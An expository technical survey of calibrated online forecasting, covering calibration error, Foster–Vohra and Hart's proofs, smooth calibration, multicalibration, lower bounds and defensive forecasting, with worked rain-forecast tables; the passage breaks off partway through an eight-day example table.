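# Calibrated forecasting when forecasts change outcomes, distributions drift or observations depend on each other

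## What calibration means and how the forecasting game is set up

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster announces and how often the events happen. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when it forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability it announces. People who rely on forecasts want calibration because it lets them take the stated probabilities at face value.

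Statisticians were the first to study calibration. Since the 1990s, game theorists and computer scientists have done much of the work, drawn by the surprising result that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent picks to cause trouble. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published the classic proof in 1998.

American meteorologists were already routinely announcing rain probabilities when Dawid described how to judge them in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). He groups days with similar announced probabilities, finds the proportion of days in each group on which it rained, and plots that proportion against the announced probability. A forecaster is calibrated if the plot follows the diagonal. The procedure doesn't require a "true" probability of rain for a particular day, a notion Dawid thought doubtful.

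The same article contains a theorem about forecasters whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. If such a forecaster learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, the forecaster must be certain in advance of being calibrated in the long run. Dawid found this more embarrassing than reassuring, because a forecaster who saw the temperature exceed their own median on 80% of days would still have to rule out being miscalibrated. The theorem establishes only what forecasters must believe about their own calibration. Foster and Vohra's theorem is about the actual record of forecasts and outcomes, so it requires a way to score that record.

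### Scoring a ten-day record

Let y be 1 on a rainy day and 0 on a dry one, and let p be the forecast. The residual is y − p. Here is an invented record of ten days, with each morning's wind direction.

| Day | Wind | Forecast p | Outcome y | Residual y − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | west | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 2 | west | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 3 | east | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 4 | west | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 |
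| 5 | east | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 6 | east | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 7 | east | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 8 | west | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 |
| 9 | west | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 10 | east | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

The 30% forecast appears on six days, two of them rainy, so the residuals for those days add up to 2 − 6 × 0.3 = 0.2. The 80% forecast appears on four days, three of them rainy, which gives 3 − 4 × 0.8 = −0.2. The calibration error is the sum of the absolute values of these totals: 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, or 0.04 per day. In symbols, with v running over the forecast values in use,

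calibration error = Σ_v | Σ_{t: p_t = v} (y_t − p_t) |.

We add the residuals within each forecast value, take the absolute value of each sum, and then add the results across forecast values. Too much rain on the 30% days therefore cannot cancel out too little on the 80% days. If we added all ten residuals without grouping them by forecast value, they would sum to zero and the record would look perfect.

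The smallest possible error for these ten forecasts is 0.4. No whole number of rainy days is exactly 30% of six, and two is the closest. Exact calibration is too strict a standard for a finite record, so the theorems use a looser one, which is that the calibration error over T rounds should grow more slowly than T. The error per round then goes to zero.

Suppose a second forecaster announces 50% every morning. It rained on five of the ten days, so this forecaster's calibration error is 0. But the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones, and their average squared residual is 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the forecaster in the table. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) makes the same point with random bits, for which a forecast of one half is calibrated but essentially useless for making decisions.

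### The game, round by round

The theorems treat forecasting as a game between two players. Forecaster issues probabilities. Nature produces the outcomes, and may be anything from the actual weather to a person bent on making Forecaster look foolish. Each of the T rounds goes like this:

1. Both players know the history, which consists of the features, forecasts and outcomes of all earlier rounds.
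2. The features x_t of the current round appear. They can be any information available before the outcome, such as the wind direction or whether it rained yesterday.
3. Forecaster chooses a probability p_t, possibly at random.
4. The outcome y_t, 0 or 1, comes to light, and the round joins the history.

What Forecaster can guarantee depends mostly on what Nature knows when it chooses y_t. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) defines two versions of Nature. The weaker, "oblivious" version fixes the entire sequence of outcomes before the game starts, while the stronger, "adaptive" version can choose today's outcome based on every forecast up to yesterday. Either may know Forecaster's method, including the probabilities with which Forecaster randomizes, but neither sees the current random draw. That restriction defines the simultaneous protocol. Under this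 protocol, a Forecaster who randomizes can keep the expected calibration error small relative to T whatever Nature does. The best explicit bound so far, of order T^0.663, comes from *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026).

In the remaining case, Nature reacts to the current forecast. In this announced-first protocol, p_t is public before y_t is determined. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, call such forecasts "leaky" and give a simple example in which an agent who controls the event makes it happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every residual is then at least one half in absolute value, and residuals at the same forecast value all have the same sign, so they don't cancel. After ten rounds, the calibration error is at least 5.

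A Forecaster who never randomizes gains nothing from the simultaneous protocol, because Nature knows the method and can work out the forecast before choosing the outcome, just as if it had been announced first. The announced-first setting can also arise when nobody is trying to make the forecast wrong. For example, when an election forecast changes turnout, the electorate plays the role of Nature.

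### One formula, many tests

Calibration error sorts the rounds by forecast value and by nothing else. A critic of the ten-day record might prefer to sort by wind, or to look only at days that followed rain. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, works with a general form that covers all such complaints:

Σ_t c(x_t, p_t)(y_t − p_t).

The test function c gives each round a weight, here between −1 and 1, which may depend on the features and the forecast. A forecaster passes the test if the weighted sum is small compared with T. Dawid had already allowed a version with weights 0 and 1, in which a critic picks a test set of days and may decide each evening whether to include the next day. The critic's choice may not depend on that day's outcome. Otherwise, the critic could select only the dry days and find fault with any forecaster who ever gave rain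 a chance.

Ordinary calibration is the case in which c may be any function of the forecast alone. The critic gets the largest possible sum from the ten-day record by putting weight 1 on the 30% forecasts and weight −1 on the 80% forecasts, for a total of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. This equals the calibration error because the critic can choose a sign for each forecast value that makes its term nonnegative, just as the absolute values in the definition do.

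Smooth calibration requires the critic to choose weights that differ between any two forecasts by no more than the forecasts themselves differ. On the ten-day record, the weights for 0.3 and 0.8 can therefore be at most 0.5 apart, which lowers the largest sum to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This largest sum is the smooth calibration error.

The restriction matters when forecasts are close together. In an example from Foster and Hart, a forecaster announces 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and 29.99% on another 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. The calibration error is about 50 for each of the two values and 100.03 in all. The smooth calibration error is only about 0.02, because a gradual weight is almost the same for both forecasts and it rained on 90 of the 300 days. Ji and Gu start instead from a perfectly calibrated run of 50% forecasts and change each one by a different tiny amount. Each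 round then forms its own category, so the calibration error rises from zero to the order of T, although no reader of the forecasts would notice a change. Smooth calibration is less strict, and Forecaster can guarantee it even in the announced-first protocol.

Neither notion depends on wind direction. In the ten-day record, it rained on four of the five west-wind days and one of the five east-wind days, while the forecasts averaged 50% in each group. On west-wind days the residuals add up to 1.1 at the 30% forecast and 0.4 at the 80% forecast, so the calibration error for that group is 1.5. On east-wind days they add up to −0.9 and −0.6, which also gives an error of 1.5. The record is badly calibrated in both groups even though its overall calibration is the best possible. Forecasting 80% on west-wind days and 20% on east-wind days would have given zero calibration error in each group.

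Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a list. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the term out of concern for fairness. Its motivating case is a population in which the event is certain for one half and impossible for the other. Forecasting a probability of one half for everyone is calibrated for the whole population but treats two plainly different groups alike. The critic's test functions may now be any function of the forecast multiplied by the indicator of a group on the list. The multicalibration error is the largest calibration error of any such group.

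| Notion | Test functions the critic may use | Largest sum on the ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Right on average | the constants 1 and −1 | 0 |
| Smooth calibration | functions of the forecast that change gradually | 0.1 |
| Ordinary calibration | any function of the forecast | 0.4 |
| Multicalibration (west, east) | group indicator times any function of the forecast | 1.5 |

*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) sets out this family for predictors on a fixed population. It keeps the group indicator and varies only the weight on the forecast. A constant weight gives "multiaccuracy", which requires only that the average forecast in each group match the average outcome. Weights that change gradually with the forecast give a smooth form of multicalibration, and indicators of narrow forecast intervals give full multicalibration.

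A longer list of tests can make the game harder, though not always. With a handful of groups that depend only on the features, Forecaster can run a separate copy of a calibrated method for each combination of groups, such as one for west-wind days and one for east-wind days. The game can become harder when membership also depends on the forecast. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) uses three such groups, made up of the rounds in which the forecast is well above, well below or close to the true probability, which is supplied as a feature. Even then, no Forecaster can keep the multicalibration error below the order of T^(2/3). In ordinary calibration, Forecaster can achieve T^0.663. The known exponents differ only slightly, but the gap proves that the two problems are different.

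### Intervals and coverage

Many forecasts concern a quantity rather than a yes-or-no event. A quantile forecast is a number that the outcome should stay at or below with a stated probability. A prediction set is a set of values that should contain the outcome with a stated probability 1 − α. Dawid gives the example of a forecast that the day's maximum temperature in Denver will lie between 63 and 67 °F with probability 75%. The outcome is covered if it falls inside the set. For a 90% set, the residual is 0.1 in a covered round and −0.9 in a missed one. Counting misses instead would reverse these signs. Test functions can weight these residuals as before.

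*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a standard way of building such sets, called split conformal inference. A forecaster fits any model that predicts temperature, then measures how far off the model was on each of 99 past days not used in the fitting. If the 90th smallest of these errors is 4 degrees, today's prediction set is every temperature within 4 degrees of today's prediction. The set contains today's temperature with probability 90/100 if no two errors tie and the 99 past days and today are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would leave their joint distribution unchanged.

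This probability is an average over all the ways the 99 old days could have turned out. Next-round coverage is the chance of covering the next outcome given the 99 that did occur, and it may be somewhat higher or lower than the average. Long-run coverage is the fraction of past rounds in which the outcome fell inside the set. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) strictly separates the two because a method can guarantee long-run coverage without any assumption about the data, while guaranteeing next-round coverage always requires one.

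Long-run coverage can be close to its target even when next-round coverage is far from it every day, as a trick that Perdomo and Recht analyse shows. To reach 90% long-run coverage, a forecaster can announce a set containing every possible temperature on nine days out of ten and the empty set on the tenth. After T days, long-run coverage differs from 90% by an amount that shrinks like 1/T, even though the forecaster uses no temperature data. Next-round coverage is 100% on the first nine days and 0% on the tenth.

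For rain, too, a small calibration error describes only past rounds and doesn't establish that tomorrow's 30% forecast should be believed. On a morning with a west wind, the ten-day record would give good reason to doubt that forecast.

### The conditions that remain

The calibration theorems don't assume that outcomes follow a probability distribution, but they do have other conditions. This report examines which of those conditions fail when forecasts influence events, distributions drift, observations depend on one another, or outcomes arrive late.

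Feedback changes the order of moves. If the outcome responds to the published forecast, Nature chooses knowing p_t, so a theorem for the simultaneous protocol does not apply. Delay leaves the history incomplete, and Forecaster cannot correct residuals that are still unknown. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, had already found that a coherent forecaster who knows all previous outcomes always expects to be calibrated, and that without this knowledge the expectation holds only under further conditions.

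Drift and serial dependence violate neither condition. The guarantee on the average holds for any sequence, including sequences that drift and sequences in which rain follows rain. But drift and dependence can make the guarantee less useful to someone who has to act tomorrow, because forecasts can be correct on average over ten years and still be bad in the current year, and a pattern that none of the listed test functions detects can persist indefinitely. Guaranteeing coverage in the next round requires an assumption such as exchangeability, which drift and dependence can break.

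## Why calibration can be guaranteed on every sequence, and what the proof assumes

Foster and Vohra had written up their theorem by 1991 but didn't publish it until 1998. Hart recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that many journals rejected it without review because the result "cannot be true".

Hart found a short proof in 1995. It starts from an easier game, in which Forecaster has a copy of Nature's plan, and then uses a theorem by John von Neumann to show that Forecaster can do just as well without the copy.

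### When Forecaster knows Nature's plan

A plan for Nature is a rule that sets the chance of rain after every possible history of forecasts and outcomes. With a copy of the plan, Forecaster can look up q_t each morning, the probability of rain that day given the history so far.

Announcing q_t itself could put every day in a category of its own, so Forecaster rounds q_t to the nearest of N values, the midpoints 1/(2N), 3/(2N), and so on up to (2N − 1)/(2N). With N = 100, these are 0.5%, 1.5%, …, 99.5%. The residual then has two parts:

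y_t − p_t = (q_t − p_t) + (y_t − q_t).

The term q_t − p_t comes from rounding and is never larger than 1/(2N), so over T rounds it adds at most T/(2N) to the calibration error.

The part y_t − q_t is the day's surprise, meaning the difference between what happened and what the plan made likely. Take one forecast value v, which Forecaster uses n_v times, and let S_v be the sum of the surprises in those rounds. Squaring S_v gives the square of each surprise plus products of earlier surprises with later ones. These products have expectation zero. By the time of the later round, the earlier surprise is a known number, and the later surprise averages zero given the history, because q_t is by definition the average of y_t given that history. Each square has expectation q_t(1 − q_t), which is at most 1/4. The expected square of S_v is therefore at most a quarter of the expected number of uses,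 which makes the typical size of S_v at most about √n_v/2. The sum over all N values is largest when Forecaster uses them equally often, T/N times each, and it then comes to N × √(T/N)/2 = √(NT)/2. Altogether,

expected calibration error ≤ T/(2N) + √(NT)/2.

Here is the bound for a million rounds on three different grids.

| Grid values N | Rounding, T/(2N) | Sampling, √(NT)/2 | Total | Per round |
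|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 1,581 | 51,581 | 5.2% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 15,811 | 16,311 | 1.6% |

With 100 values, each one comes up 10,000 times on average, and chance typically shifts its total by at most 50, so the shifts add up to at most about 5,000 across all the values. A coarser grid makes the rounding error too large, while a finer one leaves too few rounds at each value for chance to average out.

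Setting N = T^(1/3) makes both terms equal to T^(2/3)/2, so the bound is T^(2/3). The error per round is then at most T^(−1/3), so halving this bound takes eight times as many rounds. At one forecast a day, the proof guarantees an error of at most 10% after 1,000 days, but at most 1% only after a million days, or more than 2,700 years. Foster and Vohra stated their results only for the limit as T goes to infinity. Qiao and Valiant (2020) point out in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* that the T^(2/3) rate follows directly from Hart's argument.

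### From a reply to every plan to one method for all plans

So far, Forecaster has a good reply to each plan. The theorem requires a single method that is good against every plan, and having a good reply to each doesn't in general guarantee that such a method exists. Hart gives the example that every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 justifies going from separate replies to a single method in two-player games where both players have finitely many options and may randomize.

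A one-day game shows how this is possible. Suppose Forecaster can announce only a 25% or 75% chance of rain. If Forecaster knows that Nature's chance of rain is q, the better of the two forecasts has an expected error of at most 0.5, reached when q = 1/2. If Forecaster doesn't know q, announcing 25% risks an error of 0.75, because Nature can make it rain, and announcing 75% risks the same error if it stays dry. But Forecaster can toss a fair coin to choose between them. The error is then 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability whether or not it rains, so it averages 0.5, the same as the worst case when Forecaster knows q.

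The game over T days works the same way, except that each option is a complete table of moves, one for every possible history. With two days and two forecast values there are five histories: the empty one on the first morning and the four ways the first day can go. Each player has two moves after each history and therefore 2^5 = 32 tables. The number of tables for a million days is too large to write down, but it is finite because the grid is finite, and the minimax theorem requires only finiteness. Since Forecaster can keep the expected error within T/(2N) + √(NT)/2 against any plan known in advance, some randomized choice of table keeps it within the same bound against every plan.

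Forecaster can make a separate random choice each morning, with probabilities that depend on the history, instead of drawing an entire table at random before the first day. A 1953 theorem by Harold Kuhn implies that both methods do equally well.

The guarantee is about the average error over Forecaster's random draws, so the error can be larger for an unlucky series of draws. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, show that Forecaster can also keep the long-run error small with probability one.

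### Foster's two-value method

Hart's argument shows that a good method exists, but finding it this way would require solving an astronomically large game. Foster's *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999) gives a rule simple enough to follow with pencil and paper.

Divide the range from 0 to 1 into N equal intervals and use their midpoints as forecasts, which gives the same grid as before. For each forecast value, keep a count of the days on which it was the forecast and of the rainy days among them. Then, each morning:

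1. If the rain frequency for some forecast value lies inside that value's own interval, announce that value. A value with no days yet counts as inside.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring values such that it has rained too often at the lower one and too rarely at the upper one, and choose between them at random.

When no frequency lies inside its interval, such a pair always exists. The lowest value's interval starts at 0, so it can't have rained too rarely there and must have rained too often. At the highest value it must have rained too rarely, because that interval ends at 1. So somewhere in the list of values, one with too much rain is directly below one with too little.

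Suppose N = 10 and the pair is 25% and 35%, whose intervals meet at 30%. Forecaster has announced 25% on 40 days, of which 16 were rainy, 4 more than the 12 that a frequency of 30% would give. Forecaster has announced 35% on 50 days, of which 10 were rainy, 5 fewer than the 15 that 30% would give. The rule gives each value a probability proportional to the other value's error, so 25% gets 5/9 and 35% gets 4/9.

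The sum of the squared errors is now 4² + 5² = 41. This is what it can become by the evening:

| Weather | After announcing 25% (chance 5/9) | After announcing 35% (chance 4/9) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 4.7² + 5² = 47.09 | 4² + 4.3² = 34.49 | 41.49 |
| Dry | 3.7² + 5² = 38.69 | 4² + 5.3² = 44.09 | 41.09 |

Rain makes the record worse at 25% and better at 35%, and a dry day does the opposite. With these probabilities, the two effects almost cancel whether or not it rains, so Forecaster doesn't need to know the weather in advance.

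In general, the sum of the squared errors over all N values grows by at most 1 per round on average, so it is at most T after T rounds. The N errors then add up to at most √(NT). A frequency inside its interval can also be up to 1/(2N) from the midpoint, which adds at most T/(2N) over T rounds. The total, √(NT) + T/(2N), is again of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds and N = 100, it is 15,000, or 1.5% per round, compared with 1% for the method that Hart's proof shows to exist.

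Foster derives the result from David Blackwell's 1956 theorem about games whose payoffs are lists of numbers. Blackwell found the condition under which a player can steer the average payoff into a chosen region whatever the opponent does. In Foster's game, the list contains the excess and the shortfall at every forecast value, and the chosen region is where none of these numbers is positive.

The two candidate forecasts are only 1/N apart, so randomizing between them hides at most the last digit of the forecast. This is enough to guarantee calibration even against an opponent who knows everything else about the method.

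Foster and Hart later simplified the rule further by comparing each frequency with the forecast itself instead of with an interval. With forecasts on the grid 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, their version reduces the long-run error per round to 1/(2N). No method can do better on that grid, because the probability of rain could be 1/(2N) every day, halfway between the two lowest forecasts.

Neither version of the rule contains any information about tomorrow. Foster and Hart call the procedure "backcasting" because it repairs the record of past forecasts and predicts nothing. They suggest that this makes the good calibration of some well-known forecasters less mysterious. At the website FiveThirtyEight, for instance, events forecast at about 10% happened 9% of the time over 107,962 forecasts. Calibration on yes-or-no events is easy to achieve, they argue, so a good calibration record is weak evidence of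 knowledge about the events. They don't claim that FiveThirtyEight used such a procedure.

### How small the error can be

Nobody knows the best possible exponent. Fair coin tosses give a simple lower bound. Forecaster can do no better than announce 50% every time, and the number of heads in T rounds will still differ from T/2 by about 0.4√T on average, which is about 400 when T is a million.

To force a larger error, Nature has to make Forecaster use many different values, so that random errors accumulate separately at each one. Qiao and Valiant consider an obvious attempt. Divide a million days into 100 blocks of 10,000, and let the chance of rain be 1% in the first block, 2% in the second and so on up to 100%. A Forecaster who announces the true probability every day has an expected error of about 3,100. With T^(1/3) blocks, this Forecaster's error is of order T^(2/3), so the analysis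 of the rounding strategy can't be improved. But a Forecaster who announces the average chance of rain, 50.5%, every day has an expected error of only about 330.

Dishonest forecasts can also cancel earlier errors. Suppose the weather follows fair coin tosses for the first third of the days, rain is certain for the second third, and dry weather is certain for the last. If a forecaster announces 50% throughout the first third and it rains on fewer than half of those days, the forecaster can keep announcing 50% during the certain rain until it has rained on exactly half of the days with that forecast. The final calibration error can be zero, even though the forecaster knew that many of the forecasts were false.

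Qiao and Valiant give Nature two strategies against the forecaster. One is to stop early. Once the calibration error reaches some level B, if positive totals account for most of it, Nature makes it rain every day from then on. No later residual can be negative, so the positive totals cannot shrink, and an error of at least B/2 remains at the end. This strategy defeats the constant forecast of 50.5%, which is off by about 94,000 rainy days after the first quarter of the game.

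The other way is to "sidestep". If it has rained too often on the 50% days, Nature moves to a higher chance of rain, such as 75%, where announcing 50% again would increase the excess. Combining the two ideas forces an error of order T^0.528 on every Forecaster.

The analysis reduces this contest to a board game, which Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) used to improve both bounds in *Breaking the T^{2/3} Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. The board is a row of n cells, each standing for a range of probabilities. In every round, Nature points to an empty cell, which represents choosing a chance of rain. Forecaster then places a plus there to record an error of too much rain, or a minus to record too little. Forecaster may also erase any minus to the left of the cell and any plus to its right. These erasures represent cancelling old errors, since a chance of rain higher than an old forecast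 can make up for too little rain at that forecast, and a lower one can make up for too much.

Dagan and colleagues prove that if Forecaster can keep the number of surviving signs below the order of n^(1−ε) after n rounds, then some forecasting method has calibration error of order T^(2/3−ε/18). They then find a strategy that does this for some ε > 0, which gave the first improvement on T^(2/3) in more than two decades. The strategy splits the board into halves, and each half into halves again. When Nature moves permanently from the left half to the right half, every minus on the left disappears. Forecaster can then place more minuses on the right, which leaves fewer pluses there.

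They also raised the lower bound to order T^0.54389. Nature reacts to past forecasts in Qiao and Valiant's proof, but it is oblivious in this one. Even outcomes that don't depend on the forecasts, such as the weather, can therefore force an error that grows faster than the error from coin tosses.

| Bound on the expected error | Order | Size at T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| At least (coin tosses) | T^0.5 | 1,000 |
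| At least (Qiao and Valiant) | T^0.528 | 1,470 |
| At least (Dagan and colleagues) | T^0.54389 | 1,830 |
| At most (Dai and Fishelson) | T^0.66294 | 9,500 |
| At most (Hart, Foster) | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

Dagan and colleagues didn't quantify their improvement, and their proof gives no practical algorithm because it uses the minimax theorem. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^{2/3-ε}) Error Bound* (Zhang, July 2026) removed the need for minimax. Zhang's forecaster gives the board-game strategy an estimate of the chance of rain instead of the true chance, and uses a Blackwell-style correction to limit the damage from bad estimates. Its running time is of order T^(7/2) log T, which is efficient in the theoretical sense, but a million rounds would take about 2 × 10^22 steps, compared with around 10^8 for Foster's rule.

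In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3, using a simpler strategy for the board game and again a minimax proof. At a million rounds, their rate is only about 5% below T^(2/3), and constants could easily outweigh the difference. These results matter mainly because they show that 2/3 isn't the true exponent. The known upper and lower bounds still differ for calibration error, but they match for smooth calibration error, where Ji and Gu proved a lower bound of order √T.

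### More than two outcomes

If an event has d possible outcomes, a forecast is a list of d probabilities. In steps of ten percentage points, there are 11 possible forecasts for a yes-or-no event and 92,378 for an event with ten outcomes. The older methods spread their rounds over a grid of such forecasts, so the number of rounds they need to reach an error of ε per round grows exponentially with d.

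Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, avoids the grid. Each day, the method picks at random among about log(d)/ε² simple forecasters. Each one forecasts the outcome frequencies from a recent window, and the window lengths differ widely. If the frequencies so far predict the next stretch of days badly, the stretches must differ from one another, so outcomes vary less within a stretch than across all the stretches together. Peng measures this variation by entropy, which lies between zero and log d, so only a limited number of window lengths can do badly. The method takes roughly d^(1/ε²) rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. This number is polynomial in d for any fixed ε. Peng also shows that at least about d^(log(1/ε)) rounds are necessary, so high accuracy with many outcomes still takes many rounds.

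*High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) reduces the number of rounds to d^(O(1/ε)) with an even simpler algorithm. Each day the algorithm averages all past outcomes with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, starting from the most recent, and stores the average. It then picks one of the stored averages at random as its forecast, using the same weights. The same bound holds for forecasting rain in d cities at once, where all earlier methods needed a number of rounds exponential in d.

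### What the proof uses

Hart's proof and Foster's rule depend on five conditions.

1. Outcomes are bounded. Because y is 0 or 1, a surprise has an expected square of at most 1/4, and no single day can ruin a total. For a forecast of rainfall in millimetres, the argument would need an upper limit on the rainfall, and the error bound would grow with that limit.
2. Forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Forecaster can read q_t off Nature's plan only with a complete history, and Foster's rule uses up-to-date counts. Delay violates this condition.
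3. Nature doesn't see the current random draw. In the example with 25% and 35%, a Nature that saw the forecast first could send rain after 25% and dry weather after 35%, raising the average sum of squares from 41 to about 46.
4. The error is an average over all rounds. A total error of 10,000 in a million days leaves room for 10,000 consecutive days, more than 27 years, on which the forecasts are almost completely wrong.
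5. Forecaster is free to announce any value on the grid. A weather service whose policy rules out forecasts below 20% will have an error of at least 0.2 per day in a long drought, however it randomizes.

The proof doesn't assume independence, even though the sampling step resembles the law of large numbers, which textbooks usually state for independent draws. Suppose that each day has a 90% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. In the long run, two days in a row are both rainy 45% of the time, compared with 25% if the days were independent. But after a rainy day q_t is 0.9, so the surprise is +0.1 with probability 0.9 and −0.9 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. After a dry day q_t is 0.1, and the surprise again averages zero. The product of an earlier surprise and a later one therefore has expectation zero, as it does for coin tosses. The same is true of any other pattern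 of dependence, because q_t is the chance of rain given the whole history.

The proof also doesn't require a fixed distribution, since q_t can be different every day. If the chance of rain climbs from 1% to 100% over a million days, the bound is 10,000, the same as in a climate that never changes. Nature's plan can even be a list of outcomes with no randomness, such as the weather that will actually occur over the next century. Every q_t is then 0 or 1, so Forecaster would make only rounding errors if it had a copy of the list. Forecaster has no copy in the real game, but the randomized method still keeps the expected error on that list within T/(2N) + √(NT)/2.

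## When Nature sees the forecast before choosing the outcome

In 1985 David Oakes and Philip Dawid published short counterexamples showing that no fixed rule for turning past weather into forecasts can be calibrated on every sequence. The reason is easiest to see with Foster and Hart's agent, the "rain-maker", who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The argument has four premises:

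1. Forecaster commits to a single probability p_t each day.
2. The rain-maker knows p_t before choosing the weather.
3. The rain-maker can choose either outcome on any day.
4. The score keeps a separate total of residuals for every forecast value, however close two values may be.

The first three premises make every residual at least one half in absolute value, and the fourth stops positive and negative residuals from cancelling, so the calibration error after T rounds is at least T/2. After a million rounds, the error is at least 500,000, while Hart's proof gives an upper bound of 10,000 when Nature can't see the current draw.

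Randomizing helps Forecaster only if the rain-maker can't see the draw. Without randomizing, keeping the forecasts secret doesn't help, because the rain-maker can compute them. Suppose Forecaster uses a rule of Laplace's and announces (k + 1)/(n + 1) on day n, where k is the number of earlier rainy days. The first forecast is 1/2, so the rain-maker chooses a dry day. The second is 1/3, so the rain-maker chooses rain. The next four are 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7. Odd days are always dry and even days are always rainy, so the rain-maker could write down the weather for every day in advance and never look at a forecast. After ten days the calibration error is 5.4.

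The randomized methods avoid this result by violating the second premise. If the forecast is public before Nature chooses the outcome, only the fourth premise can still be changed.

### Grouping nearby forecasts

To expose Forecaster's errors, a critic would put weight 1 on all forecasts below 50% and −1 on all the others. Smooth calibration rules out these weights because they jump at 50%. It allows only weights between −1 and 1 that differ between any two forecasts by no more than the forecasts themselves do. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) proves that moving every forecast by δ changes the smooth calibration error by at most 2δ per round.

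Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can easily satisfy the weaker standard against the rain-maker by announcing 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. Here are the first 100 days.

| Days | Forecast | Weather | Sum of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 odd days | 50.01% | always dry | −25.005 |
| 50 even days | 49.99% | always rainy | +25.005 |

The ordinary calibration error is 50.01. But a gradual weight can differ by at most 0.0002 between the two forecasts, so the smooth calibration error is 25.005 × 0.0002, or about 0.005.

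This alternation works only against this particular rain-maker. If it rained every day, the residuals would all be close to +0.5 and would add up to 50 even with a constant weight. Foster and Hart's theorem says that for any ε > 0 there is a deterministic method that keeps their version of the smooth calibration error below ε per round after enough rounds, against every opponent, even one that sees each forecast first. The method uses only a fixed number of past rounds, and its forecasts all lie on a finite grid. Their original proof is long, using a problem in online regression and then a fixed-point theorem, but there is a much shorter proof for rain.

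### Forecasting against a gambler

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, bring in a third player, Skeptic, who bets against the forecasts. A forecast of p is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. If Skeptic buys s tickets, the gain is s(y − p), and a negative s means selling. Now suppose Skeptic has to reveal, before the forecast, how many tickets S(p) to buy at each possible price. If S is continuous, Forecaster can always prevent a gain:

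1. If S(p) = 0 for some p, announce that p. Skeptic then makes no bet.
2. If S is positive everywhere, announce 1. Skeptic pays the full prize for each ticket and can't profit.
3. If S is negative everywhere, announce 0. Skeptic sells tickets for nothing and can't profit either.

A continuous function that never equals zero can't change sign, so one of the three cases always applies. Skeptic therefore gains nothing whether or not it rains, so Nature can see the forecast before choosing the outcome. This result depends on continuity. A Skeptic who buys one ticket at any price below 50% and sells one at 50% or above wins at least half a ticket's payout every day when the rain-maker controls the weather.

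Forecaster can therefore pass any test that takes the form of a continuous betting strategy. The K29 method comes from one such strategy, based on Andrei Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers. In this strategy, Skeptic bets on rain if it has rained more often than similar past forecasts implied, and against rain if it has rained less often.

"Similar" needs a definition. Vovk and colleagues use overlapping bell curves, but triangular "tents" make the arithmetic easier. Put a tent at each of 0%, 10%, …, 100%, with height 1 at its own value and sloping down to 0 at the neighbouring values. A forecast of 43% then counts 0.7 towards the 40% tent and 0.3 towards the 50% tent. For each tent j, keep a running total of the residuals with these weights:

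A_j = Σ_s tent_j(p_s)(y_s − p_s).

Skeptic's bet is S(p) = Σ_j tent_j(p) A_j. Its graph joins the totals A_j, plotted at their forecast values, with straight lines. K29's forecast is a point where the graph crosses zero. More generally, S(p) = Σ_s K(p, p_s)(y_s − p_s), where the "kernel" K measures how similar two forecasts are. For the tent functions above, K(p, q) = Σ_j tent_j(p) tent_j(q).

To see why this works, let Q be the sum of the squares of all the totals A_j. A new round with residual r = y − p adds tent_j(p) r to each total, so

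new Q = old Q + 2r S(p) + r² Σ_j tent_j(p)².

The middle term, the cross term, is twice Skeptic's gain, and Forecaster has chosen p so that this gain is zero or negative whatever the weather. The last term is at most 1, because r² is at most 1 and the tent weights for any forecast add up to 1. So Q grows by at most 1 per round and is at most T after T rounds, which means that no single total can exceed √T.

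Here are the first eight days against the rain-maker. When several forecasts are allowed, Forecaster picks the one closest to 50%, or the lower one if two are equally close.

| Day | Forecast | Weather | Residual | Total at 40% | Total at 50% | Total at 60% | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | dry | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 40.0% | rain | +0.60 | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.61 |
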